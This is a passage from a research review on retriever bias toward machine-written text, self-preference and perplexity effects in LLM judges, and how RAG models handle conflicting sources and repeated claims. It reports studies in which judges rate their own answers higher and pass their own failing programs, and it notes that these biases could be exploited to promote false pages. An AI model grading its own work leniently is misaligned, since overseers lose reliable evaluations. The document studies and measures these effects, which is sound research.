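Wang and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why perplexity might affect relevance scores. Let D stand for the vectors that the encoder computes for a document's tokens. L₁ is the loss from BERT's original training, which is the logarithm of the document's perplexity, and L₂ is the relevance score with its sign reversed. Under certain conditions, the gradients of the two are related by

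∂L₂/∂D = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂D

where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A gradient gives the direction in which a quantity increases fastest. Because corresponding entries of these two have the same sign, a small change to the vectors that follows the gradient towards lower perplexity also raises the relevance score.

The proof has three assumptions:

- The average vector of a query and that of a relevant document point in exactly the same direction. Training pushes them together but seldom aligns them perfectly.
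- The matrix that turns vectors into word predictions has rows that are perpendicular to each other and of length one. The team couldn't check this directly, because BERT uses a two-layer network instead of a single matrix.
- Training for retrieval leaves the encoder as the exact inverse of the part that predicts words.

To support the last assumption, the team attached BERT's original word-predicting part to several trained retrievers. Those that still predicted words well also tended to retrieve well, except for Contriever. The proof also simplifies how BERT turns its outputs into probabilities, and it covers only retrievers that average their token vectors. The proof makes an effect of perplexity plausible but doesn't show how large it is in a real retriever.

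### Subtracting the effect of perplexity

If perplexity does distort relevance scores, a program can estimate the distortion and remove it. The correction that Wang and colleagues proposed is

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

where β is the estimate from the regression. Since β is usually negative, the correction raises the scores of less predictable documents. The team estimated it from 128 examples of web questions and reordered the top ten results for each query. The table shows five of their 18 tests. Accuracy here is NDCG@3, which measures how well the top three results are ranked.

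| Retriever and collection | Relative Δ before | Relative Δ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B, web questions | −49.2% | −10.0% | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| ANCE, web questions | −21.0% | +35.0% | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| ANCE, biomedical articles | −33.6% | −1.9% | 71.0 | 69.9 |
| BERT, biomedical articles | −39.6% | −18.4% | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| ANCE, scientific papers | −1.6% | +26.3% | 12.7 | 12.3 |

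BERT's loss of almost eight points was the exception. In the other 17 tests, accuracy fell by less than two points or rose. However, the correction often went too far. In five tests, it produced a preference for human text larger than the original preference for machine text.

The reduction in bias doesn't confirm that perplexity caused the bias. Machine-written text has lower perplexity on average, so penalizing low perplexity will lower its rank regardless of why it ranked highly. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias further without using perplexity. They computed the average difference between the vectors of machine-written and human-written versions, then removed that component from every document's vector. Across 25 combinations of retriever and collection, 51.2% of the bias remained, compared with 64.5% after the perplexity correction.

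A penalty on low-perplexity text also affects human writers. It would lower the score of a plainly worded health leaflet relative to one full of unusual terms, even if both were accurate.

### Training as the cause

Nearly all the retrievers in these early studies had been trained on MS MARCO, so the bias could have come from that training. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested this on the collections that Dai's team had made, comparing retrievers before and after training on relevance labels.

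Before training on MS MARCO, the four retrievers tested had no consistent preference between human and machine text. Contriever favoured human text on both collections, with a Relative Δ of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on the Wikipedia passages. E5 strongly favoured machine text on SciFact (−117.2%) but human text on the Wikipedia passages (+51.0%). After the training, Contriever favoured machine text on both collections, with values of −25.5% and −22.6%.

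Training on MS MARCO shifted rankings towards machine text in five of the eight combinations of retriever and collection and away from it in three, a less consistent effect than Xion and Nejdl claim. After training, seven of the eight favoured machine text. Some of the trained models retrieved very poorly. One put a relevant human-written abstract first for only 3.0% of the 300 SciFact queries and a machine-written one first for 6.7%, so its Relative Δ of −75.9% depends on about 29 queries.

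Training Contriever on the human-written Wikipedia passages raised its Relative Δ on that collection to +96.4%, while training it on Llama 2's versions of the same passages lowered the figure to −49.7%. Retrievers can evidently learn to favour the style of the text they train on.

They also tested the perplexity explanation directly. Like Wang's team, they attached BERT's word-predicting part to each retriever and used it to compute the perplexity of the human and machine versions of each relevant document. They then counted how often the version with the lower perplexity also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity had no influence, this would happen about half the time. On SciFact the figure was 42.2% for the unsupervised Contriever and 46.1% for the version trained on MS MARCO, which favoured machine text.

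This is evidence against a simple preference for predictable text, but the perplexity measurements may be inaccurate. Training changes the encoder, so BERT's original word-predicting part may no longer decode the encoder's vectors correctly. Contriever's perplexities may be particularly unreliable, because it was the one model that didn't fit the pattern when Wang's team used the same technique.

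The unsupervised Contriever is also a problem for the gradient argument. The argument doesn't depend on relevance labels, and Contriever averages its token vectors, as the proof requires. But it favoured human text before it was trained on any labels.

### A larger comparison

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 retrievers and 14 collections. They subtracted machine text's share of the top five places from human text's share, giving more weight to higher places. The result ranges from −1, if every place goes to machine text, to +1, if every place goes to human text. All five retrievers given standard training on relevance labels had negative values on all 14 collections. Results were mixed for the three unsupervised retrievers and the five general-purpose models.

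The team then trained the three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO. The preference moved towards machine text in 34 of 42 combinations, and 38 favoured it after training. The eight that moved the other way had all favoured machine text before training. Training on these labels seems to pull retrievers towards a mild preference for machine text, whatever their initial preference.

A possible reason is that the passages people marked as relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest of the collection, by 0.21 standard deviations. Many of them probably come from well-edited sources. Machine-written versions differ from human originals in the same direction, by 0.27 standard deviations. In the usual form of retrieval training, the ideal score is

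score(q, d) = log [ p(d | q, relevant) / p(d | q, negative) ] + C(q)

where the two probabilities describe how often a document appears as a relevant passage or as a negative for that query, and C(q) is the same for all documents. Any feature that is more common among the relevant passages raises this score, even if it has nothing to do with the query. A retriever could therefore learn from the labels that smooth writing is a sign of relevance.

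This would make perplexity, or something correlated with it, one of the cues that the models learn in training. Its overall influence appears to be small. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.033 and −0.021, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. However, most of those documents differ in subject, which affects their scores far more than style does. When two versions of the same document are ranked against each other, even a small difference in score can determine which comes first.

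### An experiment that could decide

Wang's team compared the average scores of human-written and machine-written versions and attributed the difference to perplexity. Xion and Nejdl measured how rankings changed with training, but used a questionable measure of perplexity. Huang's team showed that labels, perplexity and source are related, but did not vary perplexity on its own.

A better test would vary perplexity and training separately. Researchers could train three copies of one unsupervised retriever on the same queries. The relevant passages would be more predictable than the negatives for the first copy, equally predictable for the second, and less predictable for the third. Each copy would then rank pairs of passages that differ in perplexity but have the same meaning, length and source. If the gradient argument is correct, all three copies should rank the more predictable passage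 first. If retrievers learn the preference from labels, the second copy should have no preference and the third should prefer the less predictable passage.

Huang and colleagues came closest to this when they trained retrievers with different kinds of negatives. One kind consisted of passages marked as relevant to other queries, which should resemble the relevant passages in style. The average preference for machine text was −0.023 when all the negatives were of this kind, and −0.109 when a program had selected them all from the whole collection. This fits the explanation based on labels, but the choice of negatives also affects how difficult the training is, and the team acknowledges that it can't rule out other causes. For now, the evidence that training produces the consistent preference is stronger than the evidence that perplexity alone does.

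### Relevance and truth

None of these experiments tested whether retrievers rank false documents higher. The machine-written versions were meant to make the same claims as the originals. A relevance score only estimates how well a document matches a query. If someone searches for whether vaccines cause autism, a page claiming that they do and a page refuting that claim are both highly relevant.

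A higher rank gives a false document more exposure, but it is not a judgment that the document is true. People see the top results first, and in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question using retrieved documents, the model receives only the top few. Whether a reader then believes a false document, or a model treats it as true, is a separate question.

Dai and colleagues warn that source bias could amplify misinformation and that people could exploit it to manipulate search results. Later research on planted documents examines this danger. Suppose a true page and a false one, both written by people, match a query equally well. If a language model rewrote the false page, and the new version gained the same advantage that rewritten SciFact abstracts had with ANCE, it would rank first about 62% of the time instead of 50%. A rewritten true page would gain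 just as much, so the bias helps anyone who uses a language model, honest or not. The advantage would matter less to a system that uses several results, since ANCE's Relative Δ on those abstracts was −47.0% for first place but only −14.2% over the top five.

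## Language models that grade text they find predictable

Developers also use large language models as judges. An LLM judge scores an answer or picks the better of two, usually in place of a human grader, and developers use the results to rank models and choose training data. Several studies have found that judges favour answers they wrote themselves. One proposed explanation is that a model's own writing is more predictable to it. If so, judges might favour any predictable text, a preference much like the source bias of retrievers.

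### How a judge compares two answers

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question, two answers marked A and B, and an instruction to choose the better one. Its choice is a predicted token, so researchers can turn the probabilities of "A" and "B" into a score:

score(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)]

If "A" has a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, answer A scores 0.75. Like P(True), this score is the probability of a verdict, not of the answer's words, so any preference for text with low perplexity must come from what the model has learned rather than from the formula.

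The order of the two answers can affect which one a model prefers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four families of open models, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55% of pairs. Researchers therefore usually present each pair in both orders and average the scores.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve. To measure it, researchers need some other standard of what the answers deserve. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. For pairs that included one of the judge's own answers, they calculated:

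bias = P(judge picks its own | people prefer it) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other)

Of the eight judges, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest bias toward its own answers, at 0.520. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred the other model's. Two smaller models, Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B, also favoured their own answers, while three others slightly underrated theirs.

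An unbiased judge can also get a high value, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs and some of their votes were probably mistaken. Suppose a model's answer is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people vote for the worse answer 10% of the time. They will reject the model's answer in 180 pairs, including 90 where it was better. A perfect judge would agree with people in 99% of the pairs where they chose the model's answer and 50% of the pairs where they rejected it, which gives a bias of 0.49.

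### The familiarity hypothesis

In October 2024, Wataoka and colleagues proposed that language models acting as judges favour their own answers because these are familiar. A model tends to write what it finds probable, so its own answers usually have low perplexity. A judge that favours low-perplexity text in general would favour its own text even without recognising it as its own.

OpenAI's models did not supply the necessary probabilities, so the team tested this on the other six judges, all open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people picked answer A in each group. The comparison with people matters because predictable answers may also be better. Four of the six judges favoured low perplexity more strongly than people did, and so did several newer Llama models. For four of the original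 six, the pattern was similar whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. The team plotted these results as curves and gave no overall estimate of the effect's size.

This is reasonable evidence that many judges favour predictable answers, but weaker evidence that predictability explains self-preference. The team could not test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the largest bias. The Open Assistant model, one of the judges that strongly favoured low perplexity, assigned its own answers lower perplexity than other models' answers, yet slightly underrated them. Perplexity also varies with other features, such as length. Judges tend to favour longer answers, which may have lower perplexity because their later tokens have more context.

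An earlier study looked at the same tendency without asking who had written the text. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, defined likelihood bias as the rank correlation between a text's log-likelihood and the amount by which the judge's score exceeds the human score. A value of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that the judge overrates texts more the more likely they are. They used sentences that programs had written from structured data, which people had graded on five criteria:

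| Criterion | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Data coverage | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Correctness | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Text structure | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Fluency | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Correctness, meaning whether a sentence states the supplied data accurately, is the criterion closest to truth. The bias in correctness scores was moderate, and for GPT-3.5 it was larger than the bias in fluency scores, for which likelihood is a more legitimate guide. However, Ohi and colleagues used the log-likelihood of the whole text without dividing by its length, so shorter sentences tended to have higher likelihoods, and some of the correlation may reflect a preference for brevity. They also had to estimate GPT-3.5's likelihoods with Llama 2.

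Putting eight strongly biased examples in the prompt, together with their human scores, reduced Llama 2's bias across all criteria from 0.17 to 0.02, but GPT-3.5's only from 0.38 to 0.32.

### Answers that a program can check

A judge might score its own answer above others because the text is predictable, because it identifies the text as its own, or because the answer is better. Human votes are a poor way to tell whether the answer is better, since people make mistakes and have their own preferences. Tasks with checkable answers provide a firmer standard. If a computer program fails a test, a judge that passes it is wrong, regardless of who wrote the program.

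In April 2026, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, applied this idea to rubric-based grading, in which a judge decides whether an answer meets each of several criteria. Twelve models both wrote and graded the answers. For LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the criteria were 5,685 tests that a computer could run. For IFEval they were simple instructions, such as to use no commas. The team considered only criteria that an answer had failed, and computed:

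ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most judges had ratios above 1 on the programming problems. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, because it wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs failed and only 1.9% of those unrelated models' programs failed.

Better models may make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. The team therefore compared GPT-5 with each of three other strong models, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratios were still between 5.5 and 12.3. Neither test difficulty nor program quality explains GPT-5's self-preference, since both models failed the same tests and all their answers were wrong.

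To test the familiarity hypothesis, the team sorted each judge's graded answers into four equal groups by perplexity. They could do this for nine open models. If perplexity explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 when a judge's own answers are compared with equally predictable answers from other models. They also asked each judge whether it had written each answer, and computed the ratio separately for the answers it did and did not identify as its own:

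| Benchmark | Lowest-perplexity quarter | Identified as its own | Not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

On the programming problems, judges still favoured their own answers within the most predictable quarter of answers (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.61). This is evidence against perplexity as the full explanation. However, answers in that quarter still varied in perplexity, and a judge's own may have been among the lowest, so the comparison did not completely equalise predictability. The other three groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

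The figure for HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, was only slightly above 1. HealthBench has no checkable answers, so the team used the majority verdict of five models as the standard. Its result therefore separates bias from quality less clearly than the programming result does.

Recognition fits the programming results better. Judges were lenient towards the failed programs they identified as their own and strict towards the rest. But Pombal and colleagues did not control what the judges recognised. A judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if the program looks correct to it, in which case the favourable opinion would cause the apparent recognition.

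Even when answers can be checked, a model may also approve its own errors because it repeats a misunderstanding. If it misreads a problem and writes a faulty program, it may misread the problem in the same way when grading and pass the program. This could happen without the model recognising its own work or being influenced by predictable wording.

### Changing the label and keeping the text

Another way to separate recognition from predictability is to tell a judge who wrote a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly chose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events and characters. The judges rated these selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because all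 the sentences came from the same list, no model's writing style could affect the ratings.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. But other judges also rated many of these selections highly. The team excluded two judges that used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings of each quality. After the team also accounted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was, judges gave their own selections an average advantage of 0.003 points.

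The team then described the same selections either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Ratings averaged 0.43 points higher with the "your own selection" label, while the true source made almost no difference. Six judges raised their ratings of selections labeled as their own and lowered their ratings of those labeled as another model's. In a follow-up with 90 research proposals, labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered ratings for feasibility.

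Predictability cannot explain a change in rating when the text stays the same, so belief about authorship can bias a judge by itself. The experiment does not show that judges form such beliefs when nobody supplies a label. It is also weaker evidence about familiarity than Chae and colleagues suggest. They argue that a judge should find its own characteristic selections familiar and therefore prefer them, but they didn't measure perplexity. They also used the same sentences for everyone, which removed most of the differences in wording that would normally make a model's own text more predictable to it.

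### Perplexity across languages and model families

Judges may also favour languages they know well. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether this is only a preference for low-perplexity text. The researchers paired a right and a wrong answer to each of 11,478 exam questions, available in English and 14 other languages, and told the judges to disregard the language of the answers. Most judges favoured English answers when the question was in English.

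A model may assign high perplexity to a bare exam answer only because it would have phrased the answer differently. To reduce this effect, the team had each judge answer the question freely, used GPT-4.1 to rewrite both exam answers in the judge's style, and computed perplexity over only the words that carried the answer. The difference in perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at about −0.3 to −0.4, so in a simple linear model it would account for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, still favoured English over Chinese. The effect of language beyond perplexity was largest for languages such as Yoruba, for which models have little training text.

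Perplexity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though Zhou and colleagues warn that errors in measuring it would weaken the correlation and exaggerate the separate effect of language. The correlation doesn't have to reflect bias, because a judge that knows the right answer should both find it more predictable and choose it. The study concerns exam answers, not the judges' own writing, so it has little bearing on self-preference.

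Among these 2026 studies, the one Awuni and colleagues published in September offers the most favourable evidence for familiarity. Each judge graded only other models' answers, including some from its own family. The researchers compared the support each family's answers received from a judge in that family with the support the same answers received from the other judges, so a family doesn't appear more biased just because its answers are better. On average, judges favoured answers from their own family by 6.7 percentage points.

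Same-family answers were also much more predictable to the judge. Their average log-probability per token was −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a statistical model that accounted for quality, style and length, belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by about 35%. Adding the difference in likelihood to the model reduced that increase to about 12%, with the underlying coefficient falling by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

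This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, because another feature, such as a shared way of organising an answer, could make a text both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. The team also measured likelihood over only the first 400 characters of each answer. They note that a direct test would have to vary predictability while keeping quality fixed. Until someone does this, familiarity remains a plausible part of the explanation, though the code-grading and label studies show that it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

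### From quality to truth

Most of these judges compared or scored answers on quality, not truth. Many of the differences were matters of taste. Wataoka and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while people preferred an answer that just gave the list.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, came closer to testing credibility. Judge models decided whether an answer was correct, sometimes after also reading the reasoning that led to it. The small model Qwen3-8B answered only 23% of one set of factual questions correctly. As a judge, it accepted 58% of those answers when it saw only the answer and 88% when it also saw the reasoning. The larger DeepSeek-V3.1 used the reasoning to find errors,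 and its acceptance rate fell from 56% to 35%. But when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers with it than without it.

To find out what the judges were responding to, the team inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers themselves stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were correct. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge accepted:

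| Judge | Answer only | With reasoning | True statements at the start | True statements at the end | False statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.8 | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 | 23.4 |
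| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Irrelevant but true statements at the start made every judge accept fewer answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1% of the answers, so it must have rejected at least 97% of the correct ones. Statements at the end usually had a smaller effect. When the statements at the start were false, such as that the Earth's orbit takes 100 days, four of the six judges accepted even fewer answers.

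Verdicts about correctness can therefore change even when the answer and its truth do not. Tu and colleagues describe the insertions as a disruption of fluency, but each inserted sentence was fluent by itself. The insertions made the reasoning less coherent, and the study didn't measure perplexity. A judge might also reasonably distrust a response that suddenly switches to the Earth's orbit. Making reasoning less coherent tests whether judges become more suspicious, but not whether smoother wording makes them believe a false claim.

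Persuasive text isn't always more predictable, either. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) compares four kinds of plausible explanation for a proposed answer. Each kind had an average perplexity between 45 and 60, but another model's estimate of how strongly they supported the answer ranged from 0.49 to 0.70. If some kinds mislead judges more than others, the reason is more likely to be how strongly they seem to support the answer than their perplexity.

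Other researchers have adapted the human experiments on repetition. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a test in which a model rates statements, some of which it has already seen, from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The model also rates the statements on other attributes, because repetition might raise all ratings and not only those for truth. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) makes the same comparison and reports that the effects of repetition depend on the model. Both tests keep the facts fixed and vary the model's earlier exposure to a statement, but they do not vary how fluently the statement is written.

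Extending these findings from quality grading to credibility is therefore an inference. Ohi's and Tu's results for correctness make it plausible, but a judge could rate the smoother of two answers higher and still reject both when asked whether they are true. An experiment could test this by presenting the same claim in several wordings with different perplexities, checking that people find them equal in meaning and clarity, and asking the judge only whether the claim is true. It would need both true and false claims, because a general increase in acceptance would raise the judge's accuracy on true claims and lower it on false ones.

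Self-preference may be no weaker when models grade accuracy. In Pombal and colleagues' analysis of HealthBench, it did not differ clearly between criteria about accuracy and those about completeness or communication quality. This finding is tentative because the analysis again used the majority verdict of five models as its standard.

Using several judges helps with self-preference, because each one favours different texts. When five judges from different model families graded GPT-5's programs by majority vote, the ratio fell from about 20 to 4.2. But if predictability makes judges more accepting, a majority vote would not correct their errors on a false article that all five find predictable, because they would all err in the same direction.

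## Conflicting passages: source labels against repetition

A system that answers questions from web searches often retrieves pages that contradict each other. A search on whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, for instance, finds articles on both sides. The language model that receives them has to pick an answer, report the disagreement or decline to answer. This task is closer to judging credibility than to grading two answers for quality, and the pages may name their source, which a likelihood score leaves out.

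### What makes a passage persuasive

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web paragraphs that answered yes or no to contentious questions. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and told it to use only the information in the text. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2.

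Perplexity, measured with GPT-2, had only a small effect on the win rate, and the size of the effect varied between models. Llama 2 slightly favoured paragraphs with low perplexity. Readability made no difference. The best predictor was the retriever's similarity score for the paragraph and the question, which correlated strongly with the win rate for every model except GPT-4.

The team then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not help a paragraph win, and sometimes made it lose more often. Small edits that added no evidence but tied the paragraph more closely to the question raised its win rate substantially. The models' ratings of how convincing a paragraph was were only weakly related to how often it won, so asking them directly would not have revealed this.

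The perplexity result is only weak evidence about likelihood. GPT-2's scores may differ from those of the model that chose the answer, and the paragraphs differed in content as well as predictability. The edits show more clearly that these models ignored features people use to judge credibility. But Wan's team left out web addresses and publication dates, so the experiment could not show whether a trusted source would have affected the models' answers.

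### Passages written by a model

Some language models favour machine-written passages when they answer questions, much as many retrievers favour them when they rank documents. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) paired a Wikipedia passage with one that GPT-4 had written for the same question. They kept only the questions for which exactly one of the two passages, used alone, led GPT-4 to the right answer. Given both passages for one set of these questions, GPT-4 answered correctly 91.3% of the time when its own passage was the one that had led to the right answer, but 17.7% of the time when the Wikipedia passage was.

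According to the team, the preference arose because the machine-written passages were more similar to the questions and were complete, whereas the Wikipedia passages were fragments of about 100 words.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had models paraphrase human passages instead of writing new ones. GPT-2 gave the human passages in one dataset an average perplexity of 36.1, compared with 24.7 for GPT-3.5's paraphrases. Even so, GPT-3.5 showed no clear preference for its own paraphrases when both versions contained the correct answer. When the human passage had the correct answer and the paraphrase had a false one, GPT-3.5 used the human passage about 70% of the time.

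Part of this success came from what GPT-3.5 had already learned in training. On questions it always got wrong without passages, it chose a true passage over a false one only about 59% of the time. When both passages were false, it favoured its own version over the human one 64% of the time on one dataset. When it wrote a passage from a question and its answer instead of paraphrasing a human one, it favoured that passage 86% of the time on one dataset and 75% on the other. A close match to the question therefore seems to matter more than predictable wording.

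A newer study by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, supports this. It gave four open models five Wikipedia articles for each of 2,391 questions, with the articles either unchanged or processed in one of 13 ways, such as paraphrasing or shortening. For three of the four models, accuracy depended mainly on whether the processed text still contained the answer. Paraphrases by two larger models kept the answer about 99% of the time. The Qwen model tested answered 80.5% of questions correctly with one model's paraphrases and 81.2% with the other's, compared with 81.3% with the original articles. Deleting about half the words left incoherent text that was presumably much less predictable, but Qwen's accuracy fell only to 79.0%.

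This shows that a model can find an answer in text that is far from fluent. It is weaker evidence about how models handle conflicting passages, because all five articles were processed the same way and human text was never paired with competing machine text.

### Labels for fictional sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how language models respond to conflicting claims that come with the names of their sources. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters.

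The claims concerned 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities, so the models could not already know the answers. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, for example by making a married person single or moving an event by a few months. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. They presented each description as a table instead of prose so that writing style could not affect the choice. The two tables in each pair differed in only one value, so they should have been about equally predictable, although the researchers did not measure this.

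The sources were fictional too, which kept the reputations of real newspapers or agencies out of the results. There were four kinds: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names such as "@GrantedMortal7505". The model had to choose between the two values, marked A and B. The effect of the labels was

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

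If the probability of A rises from 50% to 65% once its table is labeled with the name of a government agency and the other table with the name of a social media user, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The team showed every pair in both orders, as researchers do with LLM judges.

All the models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Among named sources, the overall ranking was government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers.

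Because the facts were invented, this ranking can't show whether the models would pick the more accurate source. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answers favoured one source, but it chose the other when asked which was more credible. Most models also did not treat the contradiction as a reason for doubt. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less for tables without sources, although nothing in those tables could settle the question.

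### One source, two copies

The team next set a government agency, the most trusted kind of source, against social media users, the least trusted. They strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the average preference moved towards it:

| Support for the social media claim | Sources | Copies of the table | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
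| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| Two users with a table each | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |

In search results, a claim that more sources support also appears more often, so majority support and repetition are hard to separate. When two users were named above a single table, which adds a source without repeating the claim, the models still favoured the government's claim. When one user's table was shown twice, every model favoured the social media claim. A reader who counted sources would switch to the social media claim when a second user supported it, but not when the same user's table was repeated, because the copy adds no evidence.

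The separation is not perfect, because a second name in a heading is easier to overlook than a whole table, and the models may have given the extra source too little weight partly for that reason. But a second source added little even when it had its own table. Two users with a table each moved the average only 3.9 points further than one user's table shown twice.

Source labels still had some effect, since repetition had an even stronger effect when neither claim had a source. People in the experiment with a truthful and an untruthful voice could have forgotten where a claim came from, but the models' prompt included the user's name above both copies of the claim.

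### Instructions and retraining

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved answers back towards the government, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking.

They then retrained one of their smallest models, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimised

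loss = 0.2 × D(original, new without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, new with repetition)

where "original" stands for the unmodified model's answer probabilities when nothing is repeated. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The part weighted 0.2 keeps the model's existing source preferences, and the part weighted 0.8 penalises any change that repetition causes. The researchers trained with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested with government agencies and social media users, which the model had not encountered in this training.

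When a claim without a source competed with a government claim, the retraining and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repeating the unsourced claim by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Before retraining, repetition had turned the original preference into a 16.3-point preference for the unsourced claim. Afterwards, the government kept a lead of about 12 points despite the repetition.

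When the government was compared with social media users, the remedy cut the effect of repetition by 78.3%, from 33.2 points to 7.2, and raised the preference for the government from 3.4 points to 9.1. The government was still only about two points ahead after repetition, so the remedy barely restored the ranking in the case that best resembles a rumour.

The result comes from one small model, and the credibility prompt contributed to it. The repeated tables were also exact copies, which a program could have deleted. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that duplicates in real search results are harder to identify and should not be removed without regard to their source. Two news agencies that independently report the same figure are better evidence than one. The remedy also preserves the model's initial preferences, so a model that wrongly prefers a government agency will keep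 doing so however many other sources disagree.

### Paraphrases and reasoning models

Copies on the web often differ in wording. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether paraphrases have a similar effect, using contentious yes-or-no questions and extracts from real web pages. Each model first answered without any documents, then received up to ten that all opposed its answer. These were either different web extracts or paraphrases of a single extract, which an OpenAI model had written. The table shows how often the models changed their answers:

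| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Paraphrases changed more answers in every model, but it took more of them to change an answer. The Llama answers that changed did so after an average of 1.3 different documents or 1.7 paraphrases. With only one or two passages, different documents changed more of Llama's answers, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

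Repetition may not be the only reason for the difference. The paraphrases, unlike the other documents, were machine-written, and they may have stated their case more clearly. The dataset also averaged fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so the sets of different documents may often have been smaller than the sets of paraphrases. The safer conclusion is that several versions of one document can influence a model about as much as several independent documents.

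When the models started with one document on each side, they changed their answers less often and paraphrases lost much of their influence. Different documents then influenced Llama more than paraphrases did, but paraphrases still had more influence on some of the smaller models. A dissenting page in the search results may therefore offer some protection, although repetition still had a large effect in Schuster's experiments, which always included a dissenting table.

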